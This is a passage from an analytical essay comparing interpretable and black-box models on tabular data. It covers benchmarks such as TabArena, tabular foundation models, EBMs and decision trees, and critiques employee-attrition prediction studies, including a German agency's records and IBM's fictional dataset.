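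A practical objection to simple models is the cost of finding them. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accepts that opaque models may be more accurate across a wider range of tasks, but says a transparent model might match them on a specific problem if someone invests the time, effort and expertise to find it. Rudin agrees that this can take considerable work and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it, but argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. This argument is persuasive for parole decisions, but less so for a firm deciding whom to invite to a career interview.

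Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, and she reported never having found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. That is one researcher's experience, mostly with structured data, and no theorem rules out an exception. If a hospital's black box identified more patients in danger than any interpretable model could, the hospital would have to weigh the benefit to those additional patients against the harm done by unreliable explanations, and the argument about faithfulness does not establish which matters more.

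## Benchmarks across many datasets

Researchers cannot work out from theory how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model on ordinary tables, so they run many models on many datasets and compare the scores. Different black-box models have come first in these benchmarks over the past few years. The best readable models rank well below the current leaders, although the difference in accuracy is often only a few percentage points.

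### From tree ensembles to foundation models

Neural networks transformed the analysis of images and text in the 2010s, but not of tabular data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks with tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, on 45 datasets and found that the tree ensembles predicted better. According to *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), one reason is that trees work well even when some columns are useless, and the scale of a variable does not affect them. A tree that splits salaries at €40,000 makes the same split if the table records the logarithm of salary, whereas a network's weighted sums change.

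DARPA's diagram, which ranked deep networks highest for performance, was therefore a poor guide to tabular data at the time. A company that replaced a decision tree with a neural network in 2022 could often have got better predictions from gradient boosting, which is just as hard to interpret.

That ranking did not last. *TabArena* (2025), by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. They tested 16 models on it in about 25 million runs and found that recent neural networks matched or outperformed boosted trees, as did tabular foundation models on small datasets. Researchers keep adding new models to the TabArena leaderboard. By October 2026 it had 99 entries, and tabular foundation models held the first nineteen places.

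### How a foundation model predicts without retraining

A tabular foundation model learns from other tables how to predict outcomes from past cases, then applies that skill to a table it has never seen. Kong and colleagues trained theirs, which has about 400 million weights, entirely on artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, generates rows from it, and hides the outcome in some of the rows. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at filling in the hidden outcomes. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on about 35 million such tables.

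To predict resignations, a personnel department would give the trained model its records of past employees, including who left, and the record of a current employee. The model of Kong and colleagues first condenses each record into a list of 1,024 numbers. In each of 24 layers, it then compares the current employee's list with those of all the past employees, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted average of the past employees' information to revise the current employee's list. After the last layer, it converts this list into a probability of leaving.

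Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Thinking in Depth* that the model's weights stay the same throughout. The past cases are an input, so another company could give the same model its own records and get different predictions.

This makes the model harder to follow than an ordinary neural network, because every prediction depends on the record of every past employee as well as on hundreds of millions of weights. Cai and colleagues traced how predictions changed from layer to layer in several of these models. The last third of the layers accounted for 84% of the change in TabICLv2, compared with 52% in TabPFN-3. An analyst can learn from this where in the network a prediction forms, but not why the model flagged a particular employee.

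### The standings in October 2026

Cheng and colleagues reproduce the full leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. These are some of its rows. "Tuned" means the benchmark's software searched for good settings on each dataset. The foundation models ran with their default settings. Elo is a rating based on wins. Improvability is a measure of error, so lower is better.

| Model | Place (of 99) | Elo | Improvability, all 51 datasets | Improvability, 38 classification datasets |
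|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1 | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 2 | 1,948 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| RealMLP, tuned (ordinary neural network) | 26 | 1,406 | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| CatBoost, tuned (gradient boosting) | 28 | 1,389 | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| EBM, tuned | 61 | 1,220 | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Random forest, tuned | 80 | 1,138 | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 95 | 949 | 34.6% | 33.1% |

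None of the 99 entries is a single decision tree, so a company cannot use the leaderboard to work out how much accuracy it would lose by choosing one.

The EBM is the strongest readable model in these rows and ranks above the random forest. Its advantage comes from the classification datasets, where its Elo is 1,268 and the forest's is 1,151. On the 13 regression datasets, where the outcome is a quantity such as a price, the forest is slightly ahead. An organisation that uses a random forest to predict resignations or defaults because it believes forests are readable may be giving up clarity without getting better predictions.

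Logistic regression also performs better than the linear entry's overall rank suggests. That entry uses logistic regression on the classification datasets, where it has an Elo of 1,027. On the regression datasets, its Elo is only 397.

The leaderboard also has rows for models that are both tuned and "ensembled", meaning that the software combines versions with different settings. Ensembling raises the EBM to 58th place, the random forest to 74th and the linear model to 94th. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, reports a finding from TabArena that such combinations are essential for showing a model's full potential. They are less relevant to someone who needs to read the model, because averaging the probabilities from several EBMs generally produces a model that no longer has one curve per variable. The tuned row is therefore a better guide to what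 a readable EBM can do.

### What an Elo lead means

Elo ratings come from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Kong and colleagues explain that TabArena compares two models each time both predict the same held-out part of a dataset, and the model with the lower error wins. All datasets count equally, and the scale gives a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 10/11, or about 91%. By the same formula, the tuned EBM should lose to Kumo-Tabular about 99% of the time and to CatBoost 72% of the time, and should beat the tuned random forest 62% of the time.

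In an Elo rating, a model gets the same credit for a narrow win as for a wide one. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, a page of documentation for benchmarking software, illustrates this with an invented model that comes second on every dataset but gets a higher rating than two specialists that each win by a wide margin on some datasets. A foundation model with an AUC of 0.871 on every dataset would win every match against an EBM with an AUC of 0.870. This would give it a very large Elo lead, although the difference in AUC would be too small for a bank or personnel department to notice.

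Improvability takes the size of the difference into account. For each dataset, it is

1 − (error of the best method / error of this method)

and the leaderboard reports the average over datasets. If the best method has an error of 0.10 and another has 0.125, the improvability of the other method is 20%. The error is 1 − AUC on the 30 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. The benchmark uses other measures of error on the 8 datasets with more than two classes and the 13 regression datasets.

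Suppose the best AUC on a dataset is 0.90 and each model's improvability there equals its average over the classification datasets. The foundation model LimiX-2 would then have an AUC of about 0.896, CatBoost 0.876, the EBM 0.871, the random forest 0.865 and logistic regression 0.850. The EBM would be about 0.025 behind LimiX-2 and 0.005 behind CatBoost.

Real datasets will differ from this example, partly because improvability is a ratio. Reducing an error from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as much as reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2, so a few very easy datasets can add a lot to the average.

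### The gap in accuracy

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) report plain accuracy, which is easier to interpret. They used four collections of classification datasets and gave each model at most 1,600 rows to learn from, about as many as a medium-sized employer might have.

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
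|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Random forest | 84.2% | 86.7% | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM trails the foundation model, TabICLv2, by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, which would mean 14 to 51 more wrong predictions per 1,000 employees. The EBM is within a point of CatBoost on three of the collections and two points behind it on TALENT. The gap to the best current foundation models is probably somewhat wider, since TabICLv2 ranked 16th on the October leaderboard.

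These averages may not carry over to a company that trains a model on past years and uses it to predict the next one. TabArena divides each dataset at random, so the rows for training and testing come from the same mixture of cases. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, divides some of them by date or by group. In the rankings that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, foundation models lead there too, but the random forest barely beats logistic regression on the classification datasets. The two models' ratings imply that the forest would win 53% of their matches, compared with 67% on TabArena. Flexible models may lose some of their advantage when patterns change over time, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as the size of their datasets. BeyondArena's rankings include neither an EBM nor a single tree.

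### Where a single tree stands

The leaderboards leave out single decision trees, so the evidence on them comes from smaller comparisons. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested a single tree and several black-box models on seven public datasets. They measured performance with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high.

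| Dataset | Rows | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost (gradient boosting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Customer churn | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
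| Gestures | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

The neural network beats the tree on every dataset, by 1 to 5 points on six of them and by 18 on the gesture data. XGBoost beats the tree by 1.5 to 19 points. The random forest does less well, scoring below the tree on two datasets.

Logistic regression scores 0.701 on the credit data, better than the tree, the forest and the network. On customer churn it scores only 0.601, and the tree does much better. This fits the theoretical point that different patterns suit different readable models. A company that tried both logistic regression and the tree, and kept the better one on each dataset, would be 1.5 points behind XGBoost on both.

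Seven datasets are too few to estimate a typical gap, and Elhadri and colleagues ran the comparison to introduce a model of their own. The scores also do not show whether the trees were small enough for a person to read. A tree limited to one page may score lower.

### Two studies of interpretable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested the trade-off directly by comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model and used cross-validation, repeatedly training the model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. This took 68,500 runs. They also assessed how readable the GAMs' plots were.

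They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data, and that it is a misconception that only black boxes can be highly accurate. A strict trade-off would mean that every gain in interpretability reduces accuracy, so a GAM that is about as accurate as black boxes is enough to refute it. A black box may still be the best choice on a particular dataset. The result concerns modern GAMs, so it does not show that an organisation can use a small decision tree without losing accuracy.

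Kruschel and colleagues finished their comparison in September 2024, before foundation models topped the leaderboards. Later results support their findings for older black boxes, since the EBM comes close to CatBoost and the random forest in most of the collections that Eisenberg and colleagues used. The EBM trails foundation models by a larger and more consistent margin.

The larger study is by Billa and colleagues, who compared only interpretable methods. They started with the 450 datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, and dropped artificial datasets, those with too many missing values, and classification problems with more than two classes. This left 137 regression datasets, on which they tested nine methods, and 79 classification datasets, on which they tested seven. The tests took more than 700,000 training runs.

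EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, performed best on regression problems. A dataset's characteristics also helped predict which method would do well on it. On classification problems, the methods' scores overlapped, and the best method varied from dataset to dataset in ways that the researchers could not predict from the datasets' characteristics. Predicting who will resign or default is a classification problem, so an analyst who wants a readable model for it should try several kinds, not only an EBM.

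Billa and colleagues tested provably optimal trees as well as greedy ones, because the optimal method gives smaller trees with competitive accuracy. Methods that aim for such sparse models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra time hardly matters for an organisation that trains a model once a year. The program the researchers used for optimal trees accepts only yes-or-no variables, so an analyst must first turn a variable such as commuting time into questions like "more than 40 minutes?".

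The study shows which interpretable methods perform best against one another, but it includes no black-box models, so it cannot measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An EBM that ranks first among them might still be one point or ten points behind a neural network on the same data.

Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, searched the TabArena results for signs that could help an organisation decide in advance whether it needs a black-box model. They calculated hundreds of properties for each of the 51 datasets, such as the number of rows and the correlations among columns. No property was reliably linked to whether neural networks or tree-based models did better. One property was linked to the advantage of foundation models over other models, but it predicted the winner on a held-back dataset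 only about as well as always guessing the more frequent winner.

McElfresh and colleagues had earlier found, across 176 datasets, that a dataset's size and irregularity affected which models performed best. Herre and colleagues report that these conclusions depended heavily on how the tests were set up. They add that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a real pattern. Until someone finds one, a company can learn how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model only by training several models on its own records and comparing them.

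### Making foundation models inspectable

Several research groups have tried to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making its predictions easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, present a method called KernelICL. It uses a foundation model, TabICL, to convert every past and current employee into a list of 512 numbers, but it replaces the last step of the prediction with a simple average:

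predicted risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is 1 for a past employee who left and 0 for one who stayed. The weights w add up to 1, and the distance-based versions give more weight to past employees whose lists are closer to the current employee's. If the model gives equal weight to the five closest people and three of them left, the predicted risk is 60%.

On 55 classification datasets, the best version of KernelICL averaged 82.88% accuracy. A single copy of TabICL averaged 83.05%, and an ensemble of TabICL predictions 83.33%. With default settings, CatBoost averaged 81.47% and the random forest 80.70%. Showing the weights therefore lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points compared with the single copy of TabICL.

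The predictions are hard to explain because many past cases share the weight. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread by perplexity, which is 5 when the weight is as concentrated as it would be if five cases shared it equally. In the most accurate version, perplexity averaged 29% of the number of training rows. With 1,000 past employees, a manager would have to look through the equivalent of 290 files to understand one prediction. Using only the five nearest cases made the explanation short enough to read, but accuracy fell to 81.28%, a small loss of about 1.8 points compared with the single copy of TabICL.

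Eisenberg and colleagues tested their own approximations of KernelICL and found larger losses in accuracy. With 20 neighbours, the approximations were 0.8 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on TabArena-Lite and 4.7 points less accurate on CC-18.

A tree explains a prediction in a way that even five similar cases do not. Each path through it is a list of conditions, such as a short commute and regular overtime, so the employee can check whether they are true and see which change would lead to a different leaf. KernelICL can show the employee that the model matched them with five former colleagues, three of whom left, but not what makes them similar. The similarity is calculated from the foundation model's 512 numbers, which have no names. Miftachov and colleagues compare their method to reasoning from past cases in medicine and law, but a lawyer who cites a precedent is expected to say how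 the cases are alike.

In a diabetes dataset, the patients whom KernelICL treated as similar were much closer in blood glucose and body mass index, both known risk factors, than the neighbours chosen by a standard method. This is reassuring, but it is a post-hoc explanation of how the model measures similarity. Weights on past cases therefore make only the last step of the calculation readable. They can still help a manager who knows the people concerned and can judge whether the comparison is sensible, but an employer could hardly show an employee the files of former colleagues.

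Eisenberg and colleagues propose TICL³, a method that explains its predictions in terms of variables. It first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new person, it then finds up to 400 similar past cases and fits a second linear model to correct the first one's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models, so the coefficients that explain it are the ones used to calculate it. Averaged over the four collections, TICL³ was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost on 266 of 386 datasets.

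An employee could check the arithmetic of such a prediction, but each employee gets a different formula, so a works council would have no single set of rules to examine. The formula also does not show how the foundation model chose the similar cases. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a variable with a coefficient of zero may still have affected that choice, and that a small change in a person's data can alter the explanation substantially.

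They also created artificial data where they knew which variables had produced each outcome. On a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right variables, TICL³ averaged 0.54 and the EBM 0.46. LIME, applied afterwards to the unmodified foundation model, averaged 0.71. A post-hoc explanation of an accurate model can reveal more about the data than the true workings of a less accurate model do, although it may not show how the accurate model reached its prediction.

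Elhadri and colleagues, who compared trees with black boxes, also introduced a model that breaks down what an ordinary neural network has learned into separate features, describes each with a short rule, and adds up the features' weights to make a prediction. Its scores are close to those of the plain network. The rules have about two conditions each, but understanding one prediction takes an average of 19 rules on the credit data and 115 on the forest data. The rules are also incomplete. On the income data, one covered only 24% of the people for whom its feature was strongly active.

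A foundation model could also produce a readable model instead of making the predictions itself. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that takes in a table and estimates the curves of a GAM in a single pass. Nobody can follow how GAMformer arrives at the curves, but a personnel department could plot them, check them against what it knows about its staff, and use them to calculate every prediction.

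## Comparisons on personnel records

Few employers have let researchers compare readable and black-box models on their staff records and publish the results. In one detailed comparison, *Machine learning with real-world HR data*, Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli (2024) tested eight algorithms on the records of a German federal agency with about 20,000 employees. They concluded that complex models predict resignations significantly better than readable ones. The random forest did much better than the decision tree, though part of its lead may come from how the researchers divided the data. But the decision tree did slightly better than the neural network.

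### Eight models at a German federal agency

The data cover January 2018 to December 2020. Each of the roughly 680,000 rows describes one employee in one month, and the outcome column records whether that person left voluntarily within the following six months. Of the 27 predictors, 19 come from the agency's personnel systems, such as age, commuting distance, sick days, salary and years of service. The other eight describe overall staff satisfaction, the labour market and the pandemic. The workforce is settled, with an average age of 49 and an average length of service of nearly 23 years. Only 0.8% of the rows describe someone who left voluntarily within the following six months.

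Heidemann and colleagues trained the models on the rows up to June 2020 and tested them on the last six months. They chose each model's settings to maximise Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance.

| Model | Kappa | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Generalised boosted machine (gradient boosting) | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
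| Decision tree | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Neural network | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Linear model (logistic regression) | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Elastic net (logistic regression with shrunken weights) | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

They count the tree, the two regressions and naive Bayes as transparent. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each variable as if the variables were independent.

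### Why accuracy misleads when few people leave

The test data contain 115,000 employee-months, of which 1,111 belong to people who left within six months. The table compares the forest and the tree with a rule that predicts nobody leaves.

| | Random forest | Decision tree | "Nobody leaves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver rows flagged | 598 | 171 | 0 |
| Leaver rows missed | 513 | 940 | 1,111 |
| False alarms | 2,800 | 565 | 0 |
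| Stayer rows not flagged | 111,089 | 113,324 | 113,889 |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The rule that predicts everyone will stay has the highest accuracy, and the forest has the lowest. Stayers make up 99% of the records, so the rule is 99% accurate even though it finds no leavers. A model is less accurate than the rule whenever it raises more false alarms than correct ones, however many leavers it finds. An employer who looked only at accuracy, in the bottom row, would conclude that prediction was pointless.

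Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the model does than random flagging:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of rows the model gets right, and pₑ is the share it would get right by flagging the same number of rows at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The forest flags 3,398 rows (2.95% of all rows), and 0.97% of all rows belong to leavers. Random flagging would be right for 0.0295 × 0.0097 + 0.9705 × 0.9903 = 96.14% of rows. The forest is right for 97.12%, so its kappa is 0.0098 / 0.0386, or about 0.25, slightly below the published 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.18 for the tree and 0 for always predicting that nobody leaves.

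Heidemann and colleagues call the forest's score a fair improvement over guessing. The forest raises 4.7 false alarms for every correct one, compared with 3.3 for the tree. Switching from the tree to the forest would find 427 more leaver rows but raise 2,235 more false alarms. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what the agency does with a flag.

### Explaining the forest's predictions

After choosing the forest, Heidemann and colleagues applied three post-hoc methods to it. One of these, permutation importance, shuffles the values in one column and measures how much the model's error rises. Commuting distance and sick days were among the three most important variables. They also drew accumulated local effects (ALE) curves to see the direction of each effect.

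To draw the ALE curve for commuting, a program divides the distances into short intervals, such as 10 to 12 kilometres. For each employee in that interval, it calculates the predicted risk with the distance set to 10 and again with it set to 12, leaving everything else unchanged. The average difference is the local effect for that interval. Adding up the local effects from the shortest distance onwards gives the curve. Because each person's data change only slightly, the model does not have to make predictions for unlikely combinations of data, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of service. An older method, the partial dependence plot, can create such combinations when variables are correlated.

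The predicted risk of leaving rose with commuting distance up to about 15 kilometres and then slowly fell. It was also higher for people with many sick days, and highest for those who had been absent for the whole month. Risk fell with age among men but rose among women, who make up 71% of the staff. A personnel manager attributed this to the agency's extensive efforts to retain young mothers. The curve for length of service was U-shaped, whereas previous studies had often found that people with longer service are less likely to leave.

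These curves show how the forest's predictions vary, and those predictions are based on correlations. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that more working from home might reduce turnover, since commuting matters so much to the predictions. The commuting curve only partly supports this, because the employees with the longest journeys, who would save the most time, are past the point where predicted risk begins to fall.

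For individual employees, the researchers used SHAP, which takes the difference between a person's predicted risk and the average risk and divides it among the variables. Suppose the average risk is 1%. Knowing only that an employee was absent all month raises the prediction to 5%, knowing only that the person is in partial retirement raises it to 3%, and knowing both raises it to 11%. Absence adds 4 points if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 6 points. Partial retirement adds 2 points if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so its value is 4 points. Together the two values account for the full difference of 10 points. With 27 variables there are too many orders to try, so programs usually estimate the values.

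The study shows SHAP values for two employees whom the forest correctly flagged. One worked 27% of full-time hours, had an early-retirement rate of 50% and had not come to work in the past month. These factors raised the predicted risk, as did a salary of €3,781 and a pay rise of 12% over five years. Length of service, sick days, age and education mattered for the other employee, though none was important for the first. The ALE curves average over all employees, so they cannot show such differences.

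The usefulness of the explanations is less certain. A part-time employee who is partly retired and has stopped coming to work may already have arranged to leave, and a correct prediction would then give the manager little to act on. Both examples are correct predictions, but a manager using the forest would also receive nearly five false alarms for each correct prediction, and SHAP would produce reasons for those too. Heidemann and colleagues advise caution in using such explanations to justify decisions about individuals, because the explanations are approximations and can be unstable. They recommend checking the patterns against other evidence, such as staff surveys and exit interviews.

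### How far the agency's results support a trade-off

All three tree ensembles have a higher kappa and AUC than every readable model in the study. The forest's AUC is 0.10 higher than that of the linear model, which has the highest AUC of the readable models. This gap is much larger than in the example based on TabArena's average scores, where the forest was ahead of logistic regression by about 0.015.

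The tree did better than the neural network, however, with a slightly higher kappa, higher precision and the same AUC. Heidemann and colleagues treat this as an exception to the trade-off and attribute it to the general strength of tree-based methods on tabular data. They used a plain network from an R package that fits a single hidden layer, so we can infer little from the comparison about the tabular foundation models that now lead the benchmarks. It does show that replacing a tree with a neural network can make a system harder to understand without improving its predictions.

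The ranking of the readable models depends on the measure. The tree has the highest kappa of them, and the linear model's is much lower. But the linear model's AUC is 0.09 higher than that of both the tree and the neural network. Part of the reason is that the models flagged very different numbers of rows: 3,398 for the forest, 736 for the tree and, judging by its precision and recall, roughly 430 for the linear model. A model that flags so few rows cannot have a high recall. If each model had flagged the 3,398 rows it rated riskiest, the linear model would have found more than the published 9% of leavers, though probably still fewer than the forest.

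The study also did not test the readable models most likely to do well, namely GAMs, EBMs and optimal trees. Heidemann and colleagues argue that readable models failed because the causes of turnover are non-linear and differ between groups, and their ALE curves illustrate this. But a GAM could represent the bend at 15 kilometres and the U-shaped effect of service, each as one curve. The opposite effects of age for men and women would need a two-variable term, which an EBM can include. A readable model could therefore have learned the patterns they found in the black box. Whether an EBM would have matched the forest is unknown, but the study does not show that a black box was necessary.

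The division between training and test data raises a more serious doubt. Suppose an employee left in October 2020. This person's rows for April to September are all labelled "left within six months", but those for April to June are in the training data and those for July to September are in the test data. From June to July, the employee's commute, salary and number of children probably stay the same, while age and service increase by a month. A forest of deep trees could learn the combination of values that identifies this employee and match it in the test data, without learning anything about why people leave. A small tree has too few splits to identify individual employees in this way.

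Heidemann and colleagues do not mention keeping all of an employee's rows in either the training data or the test data, and the dates make it likely that some employees appear in both. If one person left every month, the test data would contain 36 leaver rows, and 15 of these (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) would come from people who left between August and December 2020 and already had rows labelled as leavers in the training data. With any constant number of leavers per month, the share would be the same 42%, or about 460 of the 1,111 leaver rows, which is more than the 427 by which the forest beat the tree.

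The overlap could also have hurt the forest. People who left in 2021 appear in the training data only as stayers, so a forest that recognised them would wrongly predict that they would stay. It is therefore unclear how much of the forest's lead comes from recognising individuals. These points are inferences from the study's design, but repeating the comparison with training data that stops at December 2019 could settle the question, because it would remove the leaver labels that the two sets share. That cut-off would also be realistic, since at the end of June 2020 the agency could not yet have known who would leave by December.

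### IBM's fictional employees

Heidemann and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that found little or no trade-off, and suggest that simulated data were the reason, though one of these studies reports real records from an Indian technology firm. *Embedding Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Models* (Chowdhury, Joel-Edgar and colleagues, 2022) reported no statistically significant differences between the algorithms tested. It used IBM's simulated attrition dataset of 1,470 employees, of whom 237 left.

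Many papers on turnover use this table, and some treat the people in it as real. tidymodels' *Job attrition*, the documentation for a copy of the data, quotes IBM's website: "This is a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists." Özden (2026), in *Improving minority-class detection in employee attrition with ensemble learning and SHAP-Based explanations*, calls the data anonymised, which implies that they describe real people. Pavithran and Vadivel (2026), in *Explainable attrition risk scoring for managerial retention decisions in human resource analytics*, use a table that matches it and describe one column as the number of years an employee has been with IBM. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the data are simulated, but add that IBM based them on real-life information.

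In fictional data, the creators determine the link between overtime and leaving, deliberately or not. A model's score measures how well it recovers the patterns they created. If they made each variable add a fixed amount to the risk, logistic regression would be hard to beat, and if they built in combinations of variables, trees would have an advantage. An employer could not learn from either result how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model on its own staff. Özden finds that overtime is the strongest predictor and that stock options predict staying, and advises companies to offer ownership-based pay, but the data cannot support that advice because they record no real employee's decisions.

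The finding of no significant differences is also weak because the test set was small. Chowdhury and colleagues set aside 15% of the table for the final test, about 220 people, some 35 of whom were leavers. With so few leavers, a recall of 79% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so one algorithm could be considerably better than another without the difference being significant. The researchers do not give each algorithm's scores.

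They then chose deep learning, partly because it was the most opaque option and they wanted to demonstrate an explanation method. This makes sense for a demonstration, but an employer with the same results would have had no reason to give up a readable model. Heidemann and colleagues similarly criticise studies that explain a black box after the fact when a transparent model would have been enough.

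The method was LIME, which approximates the black box around one employee with a linear model. It creates many slightly altered versions of that employee's data, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits the linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. For one employee whom the black box correctly predicted would leave, overtime was the main reason for the prediction, while satisfaction with the work environment and years with the same manager counted against leaving.

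Chowdhury and colleagues also examined false alarms, which Heidemann and colleagues did not. When the network wrongly flagged employees who stayed, LIME attributed the predictions to overtime, the number of previous employers and the time since the last promotion, the same sorts of reasons it gave for correct predictions. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that the model relied too heavily on overtime, and suggested that a manager could remove the variable and see whether the predictions improved. Comparing many explanations in this way is a good use of LIME because it can reveal a fault in a model. But a manager who reads only one explanation cannot tell from it whether the prediction is right. A reader could see from a small tree's first question if the tree relied too heavily on overtime.

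### What careful testing does to the scores

The IBM table is more useful for studying how researchers test their models, because two groups can run the same algorithm on the same rows. Özden did this, and so did Pavithran and Vadivel, but the two sets of results were very different.

| | Özden | Pavithran and Vadivel |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, accuracy | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| XGBoost, recall | 35% | 84% |
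| XGBoost, AUC | 0.811 | 0.944 |
| Neural network, AUC | 0.761 | 0.933 |
| Best model by AUC | CatBoost, 0.825 | Random forest, 0.974 |
| Single tree, AUC | Not tested | 0.879 |

Both studies used SMOTE, a method that adds artificial leavers to the data so that this smaller group has more influence on the model. Each artificial leaver is a blend of two similar real ones. If an analyst adds them before dividing the data, some in the training set may be based partly on employees in the test set, so the test is no longer fully independent. Özden added them only to the training data, and notes that some earlier papers with accuracies above 90% had added them before dividing the data.

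Pavithran and Vadivel do not make clear how they tested their models. They describe setting aside 20% of the table for testing, which would include about 47 leavers, but also mention cross-validation. They report a recall of 83.9662% for XGBoost, which is exactly 199 of the table's 237 leavers, so the test must have covered all of them. This could result from pooling the results of cross-validation or from testing the models on the same employees used to train them. XGBoost's recall is more than twice as high as in Özden's test, so testing on the training data, or a leak through the artificial leavers, seems more likely.

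Such errors matter for the trade-off because they help flexible models most. In Pavithran and Vadivel's results, the single tree scores 0.05 below the neural network and almost 0.10 below the random forest, but some of that gap may come from memorisation rather than better prediction. The same problem may affect the German study.

Özden's more careful results rank gradient boosting above both neural networks. The second network, TabNet, is designed for tabular data and had an AUC of 0.706. Predicting that nobody leaves would be 83.9% accurate on this table. CatBoost, a gradient boosting model, was only slightly better than that baseline at 87.2%, and both networks were below the baseline. Lowering TabNet's threshold from 0.50 to 0.38 raised its recall from 53% to 57% but reduced its precision from 35% to 32%. Özden tested neither a single tree nor logistic regression, so these results don't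 show how much performance would be lost by choosing a readable model.

Other papers on the IBM data found different models to be best. In Pavithran and Vadivel's summary of earlier work, logistic regression came first in one paper with 90% accuracy, random forest in others with 87% and 95%, and XGBoost in another with 87.3%. *Predicting Employee Turnover* found that a neural network did better than logistic regression and random forest. All of these papers used the same 1,470 rows, so the differences probably come from how each group prepared and tested the data.

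On a second public table, with 14,999 rows, a decision tree and a neural network performed almost equally well. In *Ensembles of decision trees and gradient-based learning for employee turnover rate prediction*, Zhang and Han (2024) compared ten models using the Matthews correlation, which accounts for all four kinds of correct and wrong predictions and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A single tree scored 0.950 and the best neural network, a transformer, scored 0.951. The random forest scored 0.917 and logistic regression 0.22. But Zhang and Han do not state where the records came from, and real resignations are rarely this predictable.

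### Other records of real employees

Two studies from 2025 used real records and again found that forests beat single trees. *A Comparison of Modern Machine Learning Methods for Applied Attrition Modeling* (Hess, 2025) studied a US customer service and sales company whose employees had worked there for an average of 260 days. It used personnel records, performance scores and satisfaction surveys to predict resignations two months ahead. It compared seven methods on samples of 500 and 1,000 employees: logistic regression, three versions of it that shrink the weights, a CART tree, a random forest and XGBoost.

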